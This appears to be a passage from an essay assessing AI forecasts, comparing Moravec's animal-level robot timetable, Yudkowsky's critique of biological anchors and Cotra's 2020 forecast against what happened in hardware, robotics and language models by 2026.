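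Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), thinks the missing ingredient in current AI is learning from experience. In a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he said that animals try things, predict what will happen and adjust when they are wrong, without being given examples of the correct action. Language models learn from records of what people have said, and Sutton argues that they have no real goal and don't change when something unexpected happens. He thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top.

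Patel objected that no animal can go to the moon or make computer chips, so we should try to explain what makes humans special. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people have to copy their elders to learn how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, because nobody could work it out alone. Sutton accepted this but considered copying a small addition to the trial and error we share with other animals.

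Sutton's remark is about how to understand intelligence, and it doesn't rank squirrels above machines. If he meant that developers must build AI with a squirrel's abilities before they can go further, the results in mathematics would count against him, because AI reached the research frontier without those abilities. But the models learned from text written by people who had them, so he could still be right about how intelligence develops when there is nobody to learn from.

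Lifelong learning is the strongest candidate for a missing mechanism. In the same interview, Patel observed that all mammals keep learning throughout their lives and AI systems do not, although AI can solve difficult mathematical problems that almost no animal can. Developers usually stop changing a language model's internal connections when training ends. One obstacle to continuing is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls this problem "totally curable" and estimates that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

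We can check whether a system learns continually, but not whether its world model is good enough. Rats clearly learn continually, though nobody has shown that a machine must do the same to match them at physical tasks. A robot might do just as well if its makers used a method unavailable to rats, retraining it every month on the experience of thousands of other robots.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied to the interview in a blog post, *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He objected that animals don't learn everything from experience either. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within an hour or so. It can't have learned this from scratch; evolution had already prepared its brain. In Karpathy's view, AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they use training on human text as a rough substitute.

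Karpathy thinks language models are a different kind of intelligence from animals. He compares them to ghosts because they are imperfect copies of people, distilled from human documents, and have never had a body or had to survive. On this view, a language model isn't progressing towards the level of a cat, so its failure to reach that level is weak evidence of how far it is from a person. Karpathy thought developers might gradually make language models more like animals, but that the two might also stay as different as aeroplanes and birds.

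## What the comparisons predicted and what happened

Moravec expected robots to pass through the animal levels in order, and he gave a date, a computing power and a list of abilities for each level. Much of this can now be checked. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he predicted lizard-level robots for 2010 and human-level ones for 2040. In his book of the same year, he allowed perhaps ten years for each generation, according to Case's review, *Progress in Robotics* (2000). That puts mouse-level robots at about 2020 and monkey-level ones at about 2030.

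| Level | Expected date | MIPS required | When about $1,000 bought that much | Abilities in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2010 | 5,000 | About 2003 | Some robots do several chores in unfamiliar homes |
| Mouse | About 2020 | 100,000 | About 2011 | Robots can learn from rewards, mostly in laboratories |
| Monkey | About 2030 | 5 million | About 2015, with a graphics card | Robots practise single skills in simulation |
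| Human | 2040 | 100 million | About 2020, with a graphics card | Programs do research-level mathematics, but robots lack most human physical skills |

### The hardware came early

A fast Pentium 4 processor from 2003 scored nearly 10,000 MIPS on a standard benchmark, twice what Moravec thought was needed to match a lizard. A mid-priced Intel chip from 2011 scored nearly 120,000 MIPS, enough by his estimate to match a mouse.

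The two later dates depend on counting graphics cards, which do huge numbers of similar arithmetic steps at once, an approach that suits neural networks but not every kind of program. Cards costing under $500 passed 5 trillion operations a second in about 2015. Nvidia's RTX 3080, listed at $699 in 2020, could do about 119 trillion low-precision operations a second, slightly more than Moravec's figure for a human brain. Without a graphics card, a computer in this price range still falls short of his monkey level.

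Moravec forecast the hardware separately. Case reports that a chart in the book put 100 million MIPS for $1,000 at about 2020, if chips kept improving a little longer than the industry expected. By 2004 he had moved the date to about 2030. The earlier date was right if graphics cards count. Moravec may have underestimated the computing power of brains, but even if he was off by a factor of ten, the hardware would still be ahead of his schedule for robots.

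### The robots came late

Moravec predicted that by 2010 there would be a lizard-level robot, a person-sized machine that could run a program for almost any simple chore, such as dusting, delivering packages or taking out the rubbish. Nothing like it existed in 2010, although the computing power it needed had been cheap for years. The closest match is today's robots that tidy bedrooms and load dishwashers, which came about 15 years later than he predicted.

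These robots also use far more computing power than Moravec expected. Physical Intelligence timed its first general-purpose robot model on a desktop graphics card that performs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. That equals Moravec's estimate for a human brain and is 20,000 times his estimate for a lizard.

Moravec had already pushed back his date for reptile-like robots before 2010. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he thought that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like senses and movement possible. In 1999 he expected lizard-level robots by 2010. His *Robots*, a set of slides for a talk from about 2000, gives dates of 2015 for frog-like robots, 2020 for lizard-like ones and 2030 for robots comparable to larger mammals. The slides also raise his figure for the lizard's computing power from 5,000 MIPS to tens of thousands.

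Moravec's predictions about robot vacuum cleaners were more accurate. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4*, Moravec (1998) described a small robot with 12 cameras and 1,000 MIPS that would map a home in three dimensions, recharge itself and empty its own dust. He compared its spatial sense to that of a very small lizard. According to the talk slides, such machines would have a mass market by 2010. The first Roomba went on sale in 2002, and by 2018 its successors could map a home and empty themselves. But the early models had no map and simply turned away when they bumped into furniture. They still sold well, so a robot could be useful without reaching the animal level that Moravec had assigned to the job.

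Moravec thought that sales of each product would pay for developing the next. Navigation equipment for factory vehicles would fund home vacuum cleaners, which would fund robots with arms, and each product's failings would show engineers what to improve. This did not happen. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, sold tens of millions of vacuum cleaners but never a general household robot, and filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. The money for today's household robots came largely from investors impressed by progress in neural networks.

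The need for reliability may delay household robots further. Moravec had found that factory customers wanted six months without a serious mistake, and rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs. In 2000 he wrote that commercial robots tended to use techniques about a decade after they first worked in experiments. If that still holds, the household skills that companies demonstrated in 2025 should be common in products by about 2035.

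### The abilities came in a different order

In Moravec's plan, a robot would first follow fixed programs, then learn from rewards, then rehearse actions in its imagination, and finally reason. Reasoning came last because it would build on all the earlier abilities. AI reached research-level mathematics in 2026, 14 years before he expected human-level robots, even though it lacked the physical skills of a rodent.

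The middle stages did not come in order either. By 2022, researchers had trained a four-legged robot in simulation well enough for it to hike in the Alps. Practising in simulation was predicted for the monkey generation, two generations after robots that could take out the rubbish.

Moravec expected that a monkey-level robot, if asked why there were candles on the table, might answer that its owner liked candlelit dinners and that it liked to please its owner. To answer this way, the robot would need to know what candles are for and what its owner wants. He thought thousands of programmers and experience-gathering robots would have to build up this knowledge. Language models got most of it from text instead. They can easily explain why the candles are there, but putting them on the table and lighting them safely is still hard for a robot.

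He expected automation of jobs to follow the same order, with robots starting on low-skilled work and pushing people into more skilled jobs. Case disagreed in 2000, arguing that computers were already replacing middle managers and skilled production workers, and that the jobs that remained were either too complex for machines or too badly paid to be worth automating. Case's account fits the present better, since AI agents can now do many professional freelance projects but few cleaning jobs.

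Moravec's mistake here came from the evolutionary comparison. He knew that reasoning was easy for computers in narrow tasks, but he expected general reasoning to depend on a working model of the physical world. Developers found a route he had not considered, training AI on what people had written about that world.

### Moravec's test for a missing principle

Moravec also described in *Rise of the Robots* what would prove him wrong. If greater computing power was not enough, he wrote, people would someday find animal or human skills that robots could not reproduce even with the computing power of the whole brain. Scientists would then have to "isolate and identify the fundamental ability that brains have and that computers lack". In 1999, he saw no evidence that such an ability existed.

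In 2000 Moravec estimated that imitating a rat's brain would take about 50,000 MIPS. Cheap desktop computers reached that speed in about 2008, but 18 years later robots still lack most of a rat's physical skills.

The estimate for the rat could be too low. The top of Carlsmith's main range for the human brain, 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, is 1,000 times Moravec's figure. Raising the rat's figure by the same factor gives 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, which an affordable graphics card could perform by about 2020. The condition would still hold, though for a much shorter time. But the highest estimates based on neural networks that imitate the retina are a million times Moravec's. By those estimates, matching a rat would take 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, more than any robot's onboard computer can perform, so the test would not yet have begun.

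Even if the hardware is sufficient, a shortage of data and effort could explain the gap. Language models learned from trillions of words that people had already written, but no comparable record existed of how it feels to grip a cup or squeeze through a hole, so robot developers have to collect most of their data themselves. Research effort was also limited for a long time. Moravec wrote in 2000 that only a few dozen small research groups were working on robots that could navigate reliably.

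If robots mainly lack data, they should keep improving as they practise in more places, but if they lack a principle, their progress should level off well below a rat's level, however much they practise. So far they have kept improving, and they have learned several skills that people once gave as examples of what robots could not do, which favours data and effort as the explanation.

However, a rat can cope with a new home without first practising in 100 others. If rats can do this partly because they learn in some undiscovered way, and not only because evolution prepared them, that way of learning would be, in a sense, a missing principle, even if developers could make up for it with enough data. Moravec's test can't settle this because it measures only whether machines have the skill, not how much experience they needed to learn it.

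### Yudkowsky's case against biological forecasts

Yudkowsky rejected this whole style of forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Cotra's employer and others. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the general abilities of a person. He argued that its arrival depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about building AI
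- how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge

Forecasters can plot only the first of these on a graph. A brain's computing power gives one value for the third, but that value applies to a design that evolution found and engineers will not copy. Knowing it therefore helps very little in predicting the date.

Yudkowsky's best-known argument compares computation with energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use it.

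This shows that matching a brain's resources is not enough, but the analogy between energy and computation goes too far. AI has improved fairly regularly as developers used more computation, while nobody has found that a chip becomes more capable just by using more electricity. Computation is plausibly a large part of what thinking requires, and energy only powers that computation.

He also argues that the evolution anchor errs on the high side. Rerunning evolution is what someone would do with unlimited computing power and no idea how to design a mind. Because knowledge rarely gets lost, the computation needed by the most efficient known method should fall over time from evolution's level towards that of a single brain, and possibly below it. The training runs of 2026 support this argument, since their computation is within about a factor of 100 of that in one human life and some 15 orders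 of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

The dialogue treats Moravec less fairly. It opens with him predicting human-level AI in about 2010, the date by which he expected a supercomputer to match a brain. Several readers objected that Moravec's 1988 book has a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. In the book, Moravec expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach 10 trillion operations a second, his estimate for the brain at the time, before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to do so by 2030. Both reached that speed early. In 2004 Moravec noted that Virginia Tech had passed it with 1,100 Macintosh computers costing about $6 million, and graphics cards for under $1,000 passed it in about 2017.

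Yudkowsky's imaginary self also tells Moravec that if computing power were nearly enough, supercomputers should already be better at matching spiders' vision and agility. Moravec could answer that almost nobody was using supercomputers to control robots. But the objection became stronger once powerful computers were cheap and robots still moved badly.

Yudkowsky's own record is mixed. He admits in the dialogue that in 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for AI to improve itself beyond human level. In 2021 he suspected that a larger GPT-3, trained in the same way, would stop improving at around the level he imagined for GPT-4. Nobody ran that exact experiment, because developers changed their training methods, but models built on the same basic design have gone much further than he suggested. He was right, however, that Cotra's dates were too late.

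### How Cotra's forecast fared

Cotra's 2020 report gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the original forecast has not strictly been proved wrong, but its median of 2052 now looks much too late.

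In February 2026, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traced the error. He used John Crox's check of a later version of the model, built by Tom Davidson, against Epoch AI's data. The model depends on "effective" computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. The table shows how much each quantity grew per year. The expected figure for computation follows from the other two expected figures.

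| Quantity | Expected yearly growth | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in a leading training run | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computation | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

On these figures, about three-quarters of the error in the growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude, came from algorithms. Cotra forecast spending and chip prices well. She underestimated the growth in computation mainly because she didn't account for developers making their training runs longer.

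Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers could not work directly on a task that no system could yet do. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover, than on easy ones like matching the 2012 network.

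The growth rate mattered more than the biology. Alexander describes the gap to be closed in Cotra's model as about 12 orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at growth of 3.6 times a year and 12 years at 10.7 times a year. A tenfold error in Cotra's estimate of the computation required would move the date by only one or two years. Alexander adds that using only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that has to plan over hours or days, hardly changes the result. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

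Alexander's conclusion that the anchors held up well is too generous, because nobody will know how much computation transformative AI requires until someone builds it. The review shows that the growth rates were wrong by enough to explain the late date. The anchors could also be wrong by several orders of magnitude without anyone having noticed yet.

Cotra assumed that artificial systems in 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than a brain, based partly on how other machines compare with living things, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment that Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that these comparisons have little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given almost the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Yet in 20 years algorithms become 190 times more efficient at Cotra's own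 rate of progress, and more than three billion times more efficient if their efficiency triples every year. These biological comparisons are therefore a poor starting point for a forecast, and the error they introduce could be large.

Other readers thought Alexander had not been critical enough of the method. One compared averaging the anchors to an economic forecast that allows for both the return of Christ and the arrival of generous aliens. The two extremes might cancel out, the reader argued, but including them would still make you doubt the rest of the forecast. Another suspected that Cotra had settled on a respectable date first. Alexander thought this unlikely, because she had used the only suitable study of algorithms available. The reader replied that her 2022 revision had reached an earlier date by changing several other assumptions, so she still had plenty of room to choose the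 result.

They also disagreed about reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. Yudkowsky had predicted that new methods would upset Cotra's calculation, and one critic thought reasoning models were an example. Alexander considered them too small a change to count, since models have mostly kept improving predictably with effective computation. Either way, Yudkowsky was right that developers would look for more efficient methods instead of waiting until the 2050s for the hardware.

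### Whether there was an animal stage

By Moravec's ratings alone, computers had an animal stage. About $1,000 bought a mouse's computing power in 2011 and a human's in 2020, so the stage lasted nine years, compared with 20 years in his timetable for robots.

AI's abilities showed no such stage. Even within vision, they did not develop in the predicted order. In 2015, ResNet-152 was about as good as people at naming the objects in photographs, four years before Lee and colleagues published the network that Shor compared with a bee. Language models had no animal stage because no animal can write. Anyone waiting for a mouse-level machine as a sign that human-level mathematics was near got no warning.

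Shulman had suggested that mouse-level AI might give little warning of human-level AI because the step from mouse to human could be short. Instead, developers used human text to skip the mouse-level stage.

There was still a stage before the human-level results, but its steps were human tasks of increasing length. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. In 2020, GPT-3 could do little beyond tasks of a few seconds. By February 2026, Alexander wrote, models had progressed to tasks of several hours and were close to a full day. They have since passed a full day in software. This stage lasted about six years and was visible to anyone who followed the measurements.

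Physical skills are the one area where AI may still be in an animal stage. That stage began with the insect-like robots of the early 1990s and has lasted more than 30 years. If robots match a rat's physical skills before they match a human's, the time between the two will be the first measurement of the gap that Moravec estimated at 20 years.
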